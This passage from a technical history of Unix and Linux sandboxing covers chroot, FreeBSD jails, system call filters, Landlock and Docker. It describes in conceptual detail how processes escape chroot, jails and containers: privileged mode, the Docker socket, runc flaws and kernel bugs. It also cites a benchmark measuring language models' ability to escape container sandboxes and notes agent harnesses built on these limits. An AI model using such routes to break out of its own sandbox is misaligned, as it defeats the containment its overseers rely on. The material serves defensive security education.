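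The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. It accepts only requests that are valid at that stage and shuts down if it receives any other. After a successful login, it starts a new child process with the user's rights.

About 68% of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, could now run without privileges. Assuming that errors are spread evenly, Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra rights. Actual flaws provided better evidence. Privilege separation would have contained three known flaws, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have covered. Two more flaws came to light after they had built the new version, and privilege separation contained both. One would otherwise have given root to a remote attacker who hadn't logged in. The change barely slowed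 logins, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. OpenSSH later made privilege separation the default.

The design doesn't protect against errors in the monitor, and it assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure. Two similar race conditions in OpenSSH, both disclosed in July 2024, show the difference the design makes. One was in the privileged parent process. The other affected some Linux distributions' modified versions and was in the less privileged child process. Solar Designer, the researcher who found it, considered its immediate impact lower for that reason.

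### The no_new_privs flag

Linux 3.5 added a more drastic remedy, a flag called `no_new_privs`. Any process can set it, and every program the process then starts inherits it and can't remove it. Once the flag is set, the kernel ignores setuid bits, and starting a program never grants rights that the process didn't already have. If a process with this flag runs a vulnerable version of sudo, sudo starts without root's rights, so an attacker can't gain them through the 2021 or 2025 flaw. The argument for the flag is based on this guarantee rather than on a count of prevented attacks. The flag also stops legitimate uses of sudo and `passwd` from working.

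The `no_new_privs` flag also made it safe for ordinary users to install system call filters. A filter stays in force when a process starts another program, so it could interfere with a setuid program, perhaps by preventing it from dropping privileges. Linux therefore lets unprivileged users install filters only after setting the flag.

According to the kernel documentation, the flag does not stop privilege changes that happen without starting a program. A process that already has root's rights can still change its user ID, and any process can still receive open files from another. An attacker can also target a privileged service already running without the flag.

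## Chroot and FreeBSD jails

The `no_new_privs` flag limits the rights a process can gain, but the process can still open every file its user can. Chroot hides most of those files from the process.

### What chroot changes

The kernel keeps a root directory and a working directory for each process. When it looks up a path, it starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash and at the working directory otherwise. It then follows the path one name at a time. Every directory has an entry called `..` that leads to its parent, so a path can go up as well as down.

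Chroot changes a process's root directory. If the new root is `/srv/web` and the process asks for `/etc/passwd`, the kernel opens `/srv/web/etc/passwd`. Any program the process starts has the same root. Chroot does not change the working directory. Edge (2007) noted in *What chroot() is really for* that paths without a leading slash can therefore still refer to files outside the new root.

Chroot restricts only a process's search for files. Kamp and Watson (2000), in *Jails*, noted that the process can still observe and interfere with others outside its new root directory. It can also use the network, and if it runs as the root user, it keeps that user's powers, including control of devices. A USENIX conference slide, *Chroot*, adds that a confined process can use up the machine's processor time and disk space, or probe the kernel's system calls for flaws.

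### Where chroot came from

Chroot first appeared in Version 7 Unix, which Bell Laboratories released in 1979. Many people later credited it to Bill Joy of Berkeley because of a footnote in Kamp and Watson's paper. The footnote quotes Marshall Kirk McKusick, who had access to Berkeley's source history before it was public. He reported that Joy added chroot on 18 March 1982, and guessed that Joy wanted it so he could build the next Berkeley release using only the files in one directory.

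*Chroot Origins* compares the old source code and shows that Joy only moved chroot from one file to another. The code for chroot was the same in Version 7 and every Berkeley release up to that point, apart from spacing and a comment. The log entry that appears to add chroot also appears to add the system call for opening files, which Unix had from the beginning. McKusick's guess therefore can't explain why Bell Laboratories wrote chroot.

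### The Version 7 flaw

In July 1983, Usenet readers debated whether chroot could confine guests. McLinden argued in *Security* that it could, because once a guest's root was `/usr/guest`, every path with a leading slash would start there, so no program could name anything higher up. In *chroot()*, a user called jfw (1983) described trying this on a Version 7 machine at MIT. The confined shell treated the new directory as the root but could still move up to its parent.

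Miles (1983), in *chroot()*, wrote that Version 7 let a process go above its root through the `..` entry, while the kernel in System III, 4.1BSD and 4.2BSD checked for this case and treated the root directory as its own parent. Another reader had concluded that Version 7 and 4.1BSD behaved the same way because their code for chroot was identical. Harris (1983), in *chroot()*, replied that the fix was in the routine that follows paths. He also rejected deleting the `..` entry, because many Unix utilities need it.

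Chroot set where a path search began but not how far up it could go, so a confined user could reach any outside file that the account's permissions allowed. A few lines of kernel code fixed this by checking for the boundary during the search. Harris posted the fix in *Security* for people still running Version 7 and told readers to feel free to use chroot once they had installed it.

In *Security*, Watt thought it simpler to run a second copy of Unix in a virtual machine, which he said would guarantee "absolute separation of the two environments".

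### Why root can leave

Two days after Harris's advice, Haller (1983) warned in *chroot()* that the repair was not nearly enough if the confined user was root. Root could link to a directory outside the chroot, or create a device file and mount it. A device file can represent a whole disk, and a program that reads the disk directly doesn't need to look up paths. Red Hat later added that root could alter the record of its root directory in memory.

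A process running as root can escape a chroot by calling chroot again. The new root directory replaces the old one, and the kernel stops an upward search only at the current root. If the process is working in a directory outside the new root, or has one open, an upward search from there never reaches the new root and can continue past the old one.

These escapes all work because root's powers apply to the whole machine and chroot removes none of them. A process that escapes therefore controls the whole machine. The usual remedy is for a program to call chroot as root and then permanently give up root's rights before it handles anything untrusted. It has to start as root because only root may call chroot, a rule that sudo's chroot flaw let users get around.

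A process without root privileges can't use these routes. But it may still become root through a vulnerable setuid program inside the new root directory, as Edge noted, or through a kernel flaw. Red Hat considered kernel flaws the more common source of such escalations, and chroot doesn't stop a process from exploiting them.

### The 2007 dispute

In September 2007, a proposed Linux patch reopened the question of whether the root user's ability to escape a chroot by calling chroot again was a bug. The patch would have changed a process's working directory to its new root directory if the working directory was outside it.

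David Newall argued on the Linux kernel mailing list that chroot should be repaired. He thought its main purpose was self-evidently security, and noted that countless production servers used it that way. He accepted that root had many other ways out, but replied, "One of those ways shouldn't be that chroot lets you out."

Alan Cox (2007), a senior Linux developer, answered that closing one escape route does not help when many others are open. As far as he knew, chroot was largely meant for debugging and testing. Another developer, Arjan van de Ven (2007), thought its main purpose was to give programs different sets of libraries, and said many Linux distributions used it to build their software.

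Supporters of the patch cited a passage in the specification that rules out using `..` to get above the root directory. Cox replied that Linux already complied and that another passage explicitly leaves the working directory unchanged. Edge added that the patch would break several typical uses of chroot and reported that most kernel developers opposed it.

Cox was right that the patch would not have confined root, but his broader claim that chroot "is not and never has been a security tool" is harder to defend. In *Security* (1983), Harris described an undocumented feature of System III's login program that used chroot to place a user in a separate file tree with its own password file. AT&T may have meant the feature to provide separate environments rather than to contain hostile users, but within a few years of Version 7 it was using chroot to limit what people could see after logging in.

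When the question came up again in 2014, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said it was basically impossible to make chroot escape-proof if a process inside it had root privileges, according to Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*. He still thought chroot could be useful as one small part of a larger design.

### An intruder in a chroot

Administrators had built such systems long before. File transfer servers that allowed anonymous logins relied largely on chroot to hide the rest of the machine, and some administrators also ran web and name servers under chroot.

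The best account of a person inside a chroot is *An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1992). Cheswick looked after an Internet gateway at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In January 1991 an intruder, whom he called Berferd, tried to get the gateway's password file through an old flaw in the mail program. Cheswick sent him a fake one, then spent an evening imitating a slow, badly run computer by answering his commands by hand. After Cheswick went to bed, Berferd tried to erase every file on the machine.

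Cheswick wanted to record the intruder's keystrokes and trace him but had no spare computer, so he used chroot to build what he called a jail. Colleagues told him it was not perfectly secure but would be very difficult to escape without compilers and certain other programs. Chroot doesn't hide everything, so he also removed the programs that list processes, users and network connections, along with several files that gave direct access to disks.

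Berferd found the jail and looked around for programs with flaws he knew. Cheswick didn't think the jail was very convincing, but Berferd apparently took its oddities for those of a strange machine. Cheswick reports no escape. However, chroot hid files but left the network open, and when Berferd returned on 1 May, he used the jail to attack about a hundred other sites. None of the attacks succeeded, and only three of the sites noticed.

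Cheswick closed the jail two days later at his management's request. He concluded that it had not been worth the effort, because such a jail is hard to get right and "never quite secure". He would have preferred a disposable machine with a separate computer recording its traffic. Berferd's persistence "at a very boring job" also struck him. He thought anyone who got a login on a machine had a good chance of becoming root sooner or later.

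### FreeBSD jails

FreeBSD, a free descendant of Berkeley's Unix, introduced a stronger barrier, the jail system call, in version 4.0. Poul-Henning Kamp and Robert Watson wrote it for web hosting companies that wanted to let each customer install software and manage services, which required root, without giving customers control of the machine or of one another's files.

Kamp and Watson left root's role as it was and limited where it applied. They chose this over dividing root's powers into smaller privileges because they doubted that anyone could separate them cleanly. For example, a backup program needs the privilege to read every file, including the secrets used to log in, so whoever holds that privilege can become any user.

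The jail system call attaches a record to a process and then calls chroot. Every program the process starts belongs to the same jail, and none can leave. Processes in a jail can't see, signal or debug processes outside it. In the original version, each jail had one network address. If a jailed program tried to accept connections on all the machine's addresses, the kernel substituted the jail's address. It also substituted the jail's address for the loopback address, which programs use to contact services on their own machine.

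Inside its jail, root can still read and delete any user's files, change their ownership, switch to another user, and open the network ports reserved for root. It can't:

- load code into the kernel, modify it directly or change most of its settings
- change network addresses, interfaces or routes
- mount or unmount file systems
- create device files
- send or receive raw network packets
- change file flags tied to the system's security level

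To restrict root inside a jail, Kamp and Watson reviewed every place where the kernel gave root special treatment. Of about 260 checks, only about 35 accepted root from inside a jail. The rest refused it, as did any new check unless a programmer decided otherwise, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. They also blocked the known ways out of chroot by making the kernel track the first boundary a process received and refuse to run chroot for a process with a directory already open.

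Jails had acknowledged limits. They were not designed to stop covert channels or to keep one jail from using most of the processor. The host's administrator also had to configure the host's own network services carefully, or people connecting to a jail might reach those services.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The rule that new checks refuse root in a jail can't prevent errors in the code that the jail is allowed to use. In *Escaping Containment*, Van Sprundel and Smith (2025) examined that code for ways an attacker who is already root in a jail could break out. They found roughly 50 problems, including buffer overflows, leaks of kernel information, unbounded memory requests, and errors in counting references to kernel objects. Many could crash the machine or help an attacker gain privileges outside the jail.

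They demonstrated working escapes at a hacker conference in December 2025. *Security audit of jails (39c3) done by Ilja van Sprundel*, a post on FreeBSD's forum, quotes his verdict that exploitation was "realistic and way too easy". According to another forum thread, *From the 39c3*, he and Smith traced many of the flaws to kernel code written before jails existed, when developers assumed that root already controlled the machine. FreeBSD's developers had not corrected that assumption everywhere. The suggested remedies included further audits, hiding kernel addresses from jails, and using a programming language that prevents most memory errors.

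FreeBSD's 2026 security notices report more cases, some involving the file system boundary that jails inherited from chroot. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:02.jail* (2026) describes an option that let a jail's root user mount directories, a power Kamp and Watson had removed. With the option enabled, a limitation in how the kernel followed paths let that user reach the host's entire file system. Jails without the option were unaffected.

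A month later, the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:04.jail* (2026) disclosed that processes in two jails could cooperate to escape if the jails shared a directory. One process could pass the other an open directory from outside the second jail's root. As with chroot, an upward search from that directory never reached the jail's root. Refusing to start a jail with a directory open did not prevent this, because the process received the directory after its jail had started. Johnston (2026), in *unix*, fixed the flaw by marking directories passed between jails so that no search could go above them.

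That repair was incomplete. *Новые исправления уязвимостей в FreeBSD* (2026), a Russian news report, covers three flaws that let a process remove the mark. FreeBSD fixed them in September. In *Beastie nimmt sich Freigang* (2026), a Khaos im Kiez talk in Berlin, the speaker traced the original escape to design errors more than 20 years old and said a new feature had since broken old assumptions again.

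Another September fix corrected the kernel's failure to substitute the jail's address when a program sent certain messages to the loopback address over IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system. The program could therefore contact services meant only for the host. Kamp and Watson's original jails supported only the older IPv4, so each new way to send data needed its own check, and the check for these messages was missing.

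The FreeBSD Project's *ktrace(2) privilege incorrectly validated in jails* (2026) explains that an unrelated change made the kernel refuse a privilege to root in a jail. The kernel then failed to detect when root was recording another program's activity, so ordinary users in the jail could switch the recording off. Root could no longer monitor them reliably, although the bug didn't let them escape.

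Memory errors also kept appearing, including in new code. The FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD-SA-26:38.jail* (2026) describes a counting error that could make the kernel discard a jail's record while still using it. The error was in a feature added in FreeBSD 15, and even a user without root privileges might have been able to exploit it from inside a jail. Researchers at Tsinghua University found the error with GLM-5.1, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November, OpenNET's *Уязвимости во FreeBSD, приводящие к повышению привилегий* (2026) reported fixes for 25 flaws, including a buffer overflow in a network configuration interface that could let an attacker bypass a jail.

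*An AI audit of FreeBSD*, by the security company Calif, lists 15 more kernel bugs, five of which let a local user gain privileges. The audit covered the whole kernel, so this is not a count of jail escapes, although a jailed process may be able to reach some of the bugs.

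## System call filters, from Janus to seccomp

A process in a jail can still make most system calls, and the FreeBSD audits found flaws in the kernel code that handles them. A system call filter blocks the calls that a program doesn't need. Restricted shells checked the names of commands and files, and users could get around those checks, but a program needs a system call to open a file whatever name it uses.

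### Janus

Web browsers in the mid-1990s passed many downloaded documents to separate viewers, such as ghostscript for PostScript files. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document start programs and read or change the user's files. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, set out to confine such viewers without modifying them.

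"A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications", the 1996 paper that introduced Janus, considers several places to put security checks on document viewers. Rewriting every viewer securely would take too much work, since ghostscript alone had more than 60,000 lines of code. A firewall would have to understand every document format. Changing the kernel would require an administrator's help, and a mistake there could expose the whole machine. Janus was instead a supervisor that ordinary users could run.

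Janus relied on a debugging feature of Solaris, a commercial Unix, that lets one process control another. When a viewer made a system call, the kernel suspended the viewer and woke Janus. Janus compared the call and its arguments with a policy, then had the kernel either carry out the call or make it fail. It blocked anything the policy didn't explicitly allow, and it applied the same checks to any programs the viewer started.

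The sample policy gave a viewer full use of one directory, read access to a few shared files such as libraries, and no network connections except to the user's screen. That connection went through a proxy, because any program connected to a Unix display could interfere with the others on it. Janus checked each request to open a file, so it didn't need to check the reads and writes that followed. Skipping these frequent calls reduced overhead, and Goldberg and colleagues measured no significant slowdown in ghostscript or a video player. Standard shells also ran under Janus, and users noticed no difference unless they tried something forbidden.

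Janus had only about 2,100 lines of code, which made it easier to check. But its developers had done only simple security tests, and they asked outside researchers to look for flaws.

### Systrace

Someone had to write a policy for each program, and consulting a supervisor took time. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) addressed both problems with systrace. A small part of systrace ran in the kernel, where it immediately allowed or refused calls that needed no further checking and passed the rest to a supervisor outside the kernel. One simple system call took 0.35 microseconds without systrace, 0.46 when the kernel part decided, and almost 38 when the supervisor did. If the supervisor crashed, the kernel killed the programs that the supervisor had been monitoring.

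To create a policy, a user ran the program while systrace recorded each call as permitted. Systrace could then either refuse any new kind of call or ask the user about it. This method assumes that the program behaves well during the recording. One of Provos's examples is a policy for a name server, which looks up the network addresses of websites. The policy let the server listen only on port 53, the standard port for such requests, and use chroot only to enter its own directory.

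The Unix account provider monkey.org used systrace to confine more than 200 users, with separate policies for about 250 programs. These policies allowed 71 different system calls on average, out of several hundred.

Systrace could also grant root privileges for a single system call. The network testing program `ping` needs root for only one operation, so under systrace it no longer had to be setuid.

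### How supervisors misjudge calls

MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), from an operating systems course, still pairs the Janus paper with *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), a later paper on why the approach proved so difficult. In it, Garfinkel described the mistakes he and others had made while rebuilding Janus.

Some mistakes arose because Janus kept its own record of the kernel's state, which could become wrong. Janus recorded the protocol of each network connection when a program created it. But Unix identifies an open connection by a number, and a program can make that number refer to a different connection. Janus's programmers had overlooked one way to do this, so a program could use a forbidden protocol on a protected port. They were experienced Unix programmers, and several other people read the code without noticing the flaw. It was discovered only during a rewrite several years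 later, and was fixed by getting the protocol from the kernel instead of from Janus's own record.

Janus had similar trouble determining which file a path referred to, because processes can have different root directories and some special paths lead to different files depending on which process uses them. The new version had the kernel resolve paths on behalf of the confined process, which removed several hundred lines of code from the supervisor.

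A policy on opening files also misses indirect ways to reach them. A program that can't open any file may still create one by crashing, if the system saves a copy of its memory for debugging. If confined processes can pass open files to each other, one that can only read secrets and another that can only use the network can leak the secrets together. A service outside the sandbox may also act as a confused deputy, fetching forbidden information at a confined process's request. The policy has to cover every such route, but Unix has so many that it is hard to know them all. Garfinkel noted that, in the extreme case, this becomes Lampson's confinement problem.

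Forbidding only the dangerous part of an interface was another source of errors. A symbolic link is a file that redirects a program to another path, and changing one at the right moment can send an approved request to the wrong file. Garfinkel worked through three rules meant to prevent this:

- Forbidding links to protected files did nothing about links that already existed.
- Forbidding programs to create or rename links still let them rename a directory that contained one.
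- Refusing to open links protected only the last name in a path, although any earlier directory in the path could also be a link.

Garfinkel doubted that forbidding operations could solve the problem in general. He suggested alternatives, such as having a trusted process open files for the confined program.

Refusing a call can also make a program less safe. If a supervisor refuses a root program's request to drop its privileges, and the program doesn't check the result, it continues as root. Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services after only a casual look. He recommended that supervisors either allow such calls or stop the program. Solaris could report a refused call only as an interrupted one, so some programs kept retrying. The original Janus killed a program after 100 identical refusals in a row.

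### Watson's races

A supervisor with a correct policy may still approve one request while the kernel carries out another. When a program makes a system call, it passes simple arguments, such as numbers, directly to the kernel, but for paths and network addresses it passes only their location in its memory. The supervisor reads them there, and the kernel reads them again when it carries out the call, so another part of the program can change them in between.

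Provos knew about this race and described a defense in which the kernel would use a protected copy of the approved text. Robert Watson, who had helped create FreeBSD's jails, tested how well such defenses worked. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson reported attacks on three systems that checked calls as they entered the kernel:

| System | What Watson examined | Result |
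|---|---|---|
| GSWTK, a research toolkit | 23 sets of checks | 16 had at least one race, in access controls, logs or intrusion detection |
| Systrace | A test version of sudo that logged commands | The log recorded false commands |
| Systrace | Sysjail, an imitation of FreeBSD's jails | A jailed program could use an address outside its jail |
| CerbNG, an add-on for FreeBSD | Rules that logged commands | The log recorded false commands, despite a memory defense |

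Watson's attacks succeeded every time on all three systems. With GSWTK, the gap between check and use was often only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or a few millionths of a second. With sudo, it was over 430,000 cycles because systrace had to consult its supervisor, but the longer gap didn't make the attack measurably easier. Both single-processor and multiprocessor machines were vulnerable. Systrace's defense failed because it kept the approved text in a reserved part of the program's own memory, which the program could replace on OpenBSD.

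Some of GSWTK's checks were safe because they used only the system call number or the kernel's record of the process's user, and the program couldn't change either one by writing to its own memory.

Protecting the text of a path is only a partial remedy, because the same path can later lead to a different file. Watson recommended checking inside the kernel, at the point where it uses the file, and locking the relevant objects so that they can't change between the check and the use. He had helped build a framework for this in FreeBSD, so he had a stake in the answer. He wrote in *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007) that "system call wrappers are a bad idea" unless someone is willing to redesign the operating system around them.

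### Seccomp

Linux already had a filter that wasn't vulnerable to this race, because it didn't read text in memory. Andrea Arcangeli, a kernel developer, wanted people to be able to rent out their idle computers to run strangers' code. Arcangeli (2005), in *seccomp for 2.6.11-rc1-bk8*, proposed a mode that a process could enter but never leave. In this mode, the process could read and write files it already had open, exit, and resume its work after handling a signal. The kernel killed it if it made any other system call.

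Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, replied that Linux's debugging interface could already confine a program this way. He then noticed that the program might keep running unconfined if its supervisor died, and wrote a patch to prevent that. According to LWN's *Securely renting out your CPU with Linux* (2005), Arcangeli agreed that Molnar's approach would work but thought seccomp was much easier to verify. The core of Arcangeli's patch was a new file of 74 lines. Andrew Morton, who reviewed changes to the kernel, added a note to the patch supporting the "simple and specific jail".

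Few programs could work with so few calls. In 2012, Linux 3.5 let a process supply its own filter, a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number, its plain arguments and the type of processor interface in use. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error or kill the process. A process can add more filters but can't remove one, and when filters return different results, the most restrictive applies.

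A seccomp filter can't read the memory that a system call's arguments point to, so the values it checks can't change before the kernel uses them. But it also can't tell which file a program opens or which network address it contacts. A filter that checks the number of an open file can still be wrong about which file it is, because a program can make that number refer to a different file, as Janus's programmers discovered.

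The kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and should be combined with other controls. Filtering is mainly used to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach. A confined program can't exploit a flaw through a call that the filter refuses.

Filters can still contain mistakes. Some processors support several sets of system call numbers, so a filter that doesn't check which set is in use may approve the wrong call. A filter can also refer a call to a supervisor outside the kernel, which can read the text in memory, but this reintroduces the race. To avoid it, the supervisor can copy the text, open the file itself and pass the open file to the program, much as Garfinkel had suggested.

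### A filter for a name server

Provos's name server shows what a seccomp policy can express. The systrace policy allowed the server to listen only on port 53. A seccomp filter can't make that distinction, because the port is part of an address in memory, so the programmer has to rely on the order of events. The server first opens port 53 and connects to the system log. It then uses chroot, gives up root's rights and sets `no_new_privs`. Only then does it install a filter with these rules:

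- Kill the process if it uses an unexpected set of call numbers.
- Allow it to exchange messages, read and write open files, manage its memory, check the time and exit.
- Allow it to open a file if the plain argument for the type of access specifies reading only.
- Make every other call fail, including those that listen on a new port, start a program or change the root directory.

An attacker who takes over this server can't start a shell or listen on another port. But the attacker can still read any file inside the chroot that the server's user can read, and send the contents to any address. The filter can't distinguish a stolen file from a normal response. Chroot limits which files the attacker can steal, but limiting where the attacker can send them requires a firewall.

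### New interfaces and io_uring

Filters can become outdated as the kernel gains new system calls. A denylist lets each new call through until someone adds it, and some new calls put information in memory that older ones passed as plain arguments. `openat2`, which Linux added in 2020, opens a file but stores the type of access in memory, so the name server's filter couldn't distinguish requests to read from requests to write. It would have to block the call entirely, and programs could fall back on the older call.

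io_uring, added to Linux in 2019, hides much more from a seccomp filter. A program writes a list of requests, such as opening files or sending data, into memory it shares with the kernel. The kernel can carry them out without a separate system call for each, which saves time. But the filter checks only the calls that set up the list and tell the kernel to process it, so it can allow or refuse io_uring as a whole but can't check the individual requests.

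Google restricted io_uring mainly because of flaws in its code. The company pays researchers who demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel. Koczka (2023), a Google engineer, reported in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for these attacks, out of $1.8 million since the program began. Every submission that bypassed Google's experimental kernel defenses also used io_uring. The figures show that skilled attackers repeatedly found usable flaws in io_uring, but they don't measure its share of all kernel flaws, because researchers chose what to submit.

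Google turned io_uring off on its production servers and in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. On Android, a seccomp filter kept apps from using it, and Google planned to use SELinux, a set of access controls inside the kernel, to limit it to a few system processes. Google (2023) acknowledged that io_uring improved performance and that its developers fixed flaws promptly, but considered it "safe only for use by trusted components".

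The following month, Solar Designer pointed to an attack that exploited an io_uring flaw on a Pixel 7 phone and asked whether Android's filter had failed. Koczka thought the attack must have started outside the filter, which covers apps but not system services. A malicious app would first have to take over one of those services. A review of that year's security research, Isosceles' *What is a "good" Linux Kernel bug?*, likewise found that Google's restriction kept io_uring flaws from breaking the Android app sandbox. Google has since offered rewards for attacks on a kernel with io_uring disabled, which tests how much an attacker can do without it.

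### Pledge and Landlock

OpenBSD had included systrace for years, but in a 2015 talk an OpenBSD speaker said it had failed because it had race conditions and was hard to use well. Its one success was confining the part of OpenSSH that runs before a user logs in. The speaker had argued since 2003 for dividing system calls into groups.

OpenBSD adopted that idea in pledge, which first appeared in a release in 2016. A programmer adds a line of code that lists the groups of operations the program will need from then on, such as reading files or using the network. The kernel normally kills the program if it attempts anything else. The programmer knows when the program has finished setting up and can then drop the permissions it no longer needs, so nobody has to write a separate policy for a supervisor. However, the groups are broad, and someone has to change each program's source code.

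Landlock, which Linux added in 2021, lets an ordinary process restrict its own access to files. For example, a process can allow itself to read one directory and write to another, and every program it starts inherits these limits. Later versions can also limit some network connections. Landlock checks access at the point where the kernel opens the file, as Watson recommended, so a process gains nothing by changing the path's text after the check. The check also applies to requests made through io_uring. But Landlock doesn't cover every operation on a file, and a process keeps its access to files it opened before restricting itself.

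A program that limits itself has to be trustworthy when it starts. A name server that an attacker might later take over can limit itself, but a program that is hostile from the beginning needs a trusted launcher to apply the limits first. An agent's harness can do this with Landlock and seccomp before it starts a shell, and neither the shell nor the programs it runs can then remove the limits.

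## Linux containers

Programs such as Docker build a Linux container by combining several kernel features, since Linux has no single system call like FreeBSD's jail. A harness that applies Landlock and seccomp itself is rebuilding part of a container.

### How Docker builds a container

A container's files come from an image, a stack of read-only layers holding programs, libraries and settings. Containers can share these layers, and each container stores its own changes separately.

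A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one kind of kernel resource. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) lists seven kinds, and Linux has since added one for clocks. A mount namespace gives a container its own file systems, a process namespace hides outside processes, and a network namespace provides separate addresses and ports. Some information has no namespace. For example, a container can often read the whole machine's memory use, which could serve as one of Lampson's covert channels.

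Control groups can limit how much memory and processor time a container uses, and which devices it can reach. Docker doesn't limit memory or processor time by default.

Linux also divides root's powers into units called capabilities, which are unrelated to Hardy's. In 2018 there were 38, and Docker gave a container 14 of them. Root in a container could change the ownership of the container's files, for instance, but couldn't mount a disk or load code into the kernel. Kamp and Watson had rejected this approach for jails.

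Docker adds a seccomp filter, which in 2018 still allowed more than 300 system calls, and uses AppArmor or SELinux rules where the host supports them.

Several programs set this up. As privsec.dev's *Docker and OCI Hardening* explains, the user's command goes to a permanent Docker service, which passes the request through other programs to runc. This small program creates the namespaces, applies the limits and starts the container's first process, all without creating a second kernel.

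### Giving a container the host's controls

In the simplest escapes, a program inside the container uses access to the host's controls that someone gave the container, usually to make a job easier. These escapes need no software flaw.

Docker has a privileged mode for containers that manage hardware or run other containers. It grants every capability and access to every device, and removes the seccomp filter. Root in the container can then mount the host's disk and change any file on it. The remedy is to grant only the capability or device that the job needs. *Security Guidance for 5G Cloud Infrastructures Part II* (2021), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises operators to restrict this mode.

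Developers also share host directories with a container, for example so that an agent can edit a project. If the container can write to a file that a program on the host later runs or reads as configuration, that program becomes a confused deputy. Even a project directory is risky if the developer later runs its build scripts outside the container. Developers can reduce the risk by sharing as few files as possible, making them read-only where they can, and checking changed files before running them.

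The third mistake is to give a container access to the Docker service's socket, a special file programs use to send it requests. The service normally runs as root and carries out requests from any program that can use the socket. A container with access can therefore have it create a second container in privileged mode with access to the host's disk. Restricting the first container's capabilities doesn't prevent this, because the service creates the second one from outside the first. Some build and monitoring tools use the socket to manage other containers. An administrator can keep the socket out of the container or allow only a few kinds of request through a proxy. Podman, an alternative to Docker, has no permanent service and can run without root privileges.

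Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built a set of escape tasks for testing language models. They estimated that a security professional with experience of container escapes would need less than 30 minutes to exploit mistakes like these three. They noted that such mistakes arise in developer tools, improvised test harnesses and quickly built agent prototypes.

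### Flaws in runc

A correctly configured container still depends on runc, which usually runs as root on the host. While setting up a container, runc has to handle files that an attacker may have chosen.

In February 2019, runc's developers disclosed that a container could overwrite runc. When runc entered a container, a process inside could get a reference to runc's program file on the host. If that process had root's user ID, it could replace the file's contents, and the host would run the attacker's code as root the next time it used runc. The developers fixed this by making runc run from a protected copy of itself, so a container could no longer reach the original.

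The flaw disclosed in January 2024 resembled the old weakness in chroot. While starting a container, runc left a directory on the host open. An attacker who controlled the image or its settings could make that directory the working directory of the container's first process, and from there reach the host's files. The corrected version closed such directories before that process ran and checked that its working directory was inside the container.

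Three more flaws followed in November 2025, all involving files or paths that an attacker could change while runc was setting up a container. The first involved the way runc hides some sensitive kernel files by mounting a harmless file over them. An attacker could replace the harmless file with a symbolic link, and runc would then give the container write access to the link's target. The second flaw used a similar substitution when runc set up the container's terminal, and the third redirected runc's writes to kernel settings. Each could let an attacker take over the host or crash it. The fixes made runc check the object it had opened and keep using it, which is the same remedy that setuid programs need for races between check and use.

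A user namespace, one of the seven kinds that Lin and colleagues list, makes root in a container an ordinary user on the host, so the container can't write to files that belong to the host's real root. This would have stopped the 2019 attack and most uses of the 2025 flaws. Docker doesn't use user namespaces by default. According to ivision's *Most Important Container Security Setting*, Docker's guidance recommends running the container's main program as a non-root user, with a user namespace as the fallback, while LXC, another container system, has the opposite priority.

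User namespaces also add risk because they let ordinary users act as root within a limited area, which exposes kernel code that previously only real root could reach. Docker's seccomp filter therefore normally prevents a container from creating user namespaces.

An essay on longform.social lists the 2019 and 2024 flaws among escapes from correctly configured containers, but argues that hardening containers isn't pointless. According to the essay, Docker's defaults don't strongly isolate parties that distrust each other, but a hardened configuration does. The claim about hardening is overstated, because a hardened container still shares its host's kernel.

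### Kernel flaws

Namespaces, capabilities and seccomp filters are part of the kernel. An attacker who can alter kernel memory can therefore remove the limits on a process, however carefully they were configured.

A flaw disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-31431, shows that an attacker may not need to become root. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. The flaw let an unprivileged process change the cached copy of a file. Containers that share an image layer can also share these copies, so a change made in one container could appear in another. Red Hat said the published attack was completely reliable and did not depend on winning a race condition. It also noted that CISA had added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

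Installing a corrected kernel removes a kernel flaw, but someone must first find the flaw and write the fix. Until then, seccomp and capability limits help only if the attack needs a system call or privilege they block.

### Public exploits against containers in 2018

Lin and colleagues measured how much these limits helped. In October 2017, they took the latest 100 Linux entries from each of four categories in a public database of exploits (programs that take advantage of known flaws). They removed those unlikely to work against containers, such as attacks on web browsers, which left 223. They then removed attacks that failed even on ordinary Linux and many that duplicated others, which left 88. Of these, 50 (57%) still worked with Docker's default settings.

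| Where the flaw was | Exploits that worked on ordinary Linux | Exploits that still worked with a container |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 29 | 25 |
| Servers | 14 | 11 |
| Libraries | 8 | 8 |
| Kernel | 37 | 6 |

Most of the successful exploits behind the 57% figure attacked a program inside the container from outside, so the figure is not an escape rate. Containers aren't designed to fix flaws in the programs they hold. The kernel exploits ran from inside the container, which makes them better evidence about escapes. Across all four groups, 37 exploits gained extra privileges on ordinary Linux, and only four of those still worked in a container.

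Capability limits stopped more privilege attacks than any other mechanism. Some exploits needed a capability that Docker had withheld. Others gained root by exploiting a setuid program, but only with the container's 14 capabilities. Together, capabilities, seccomp and AppArmor or SELinux blocked 86% of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups blocked 22%, including some that the other mechanisms also blocked.

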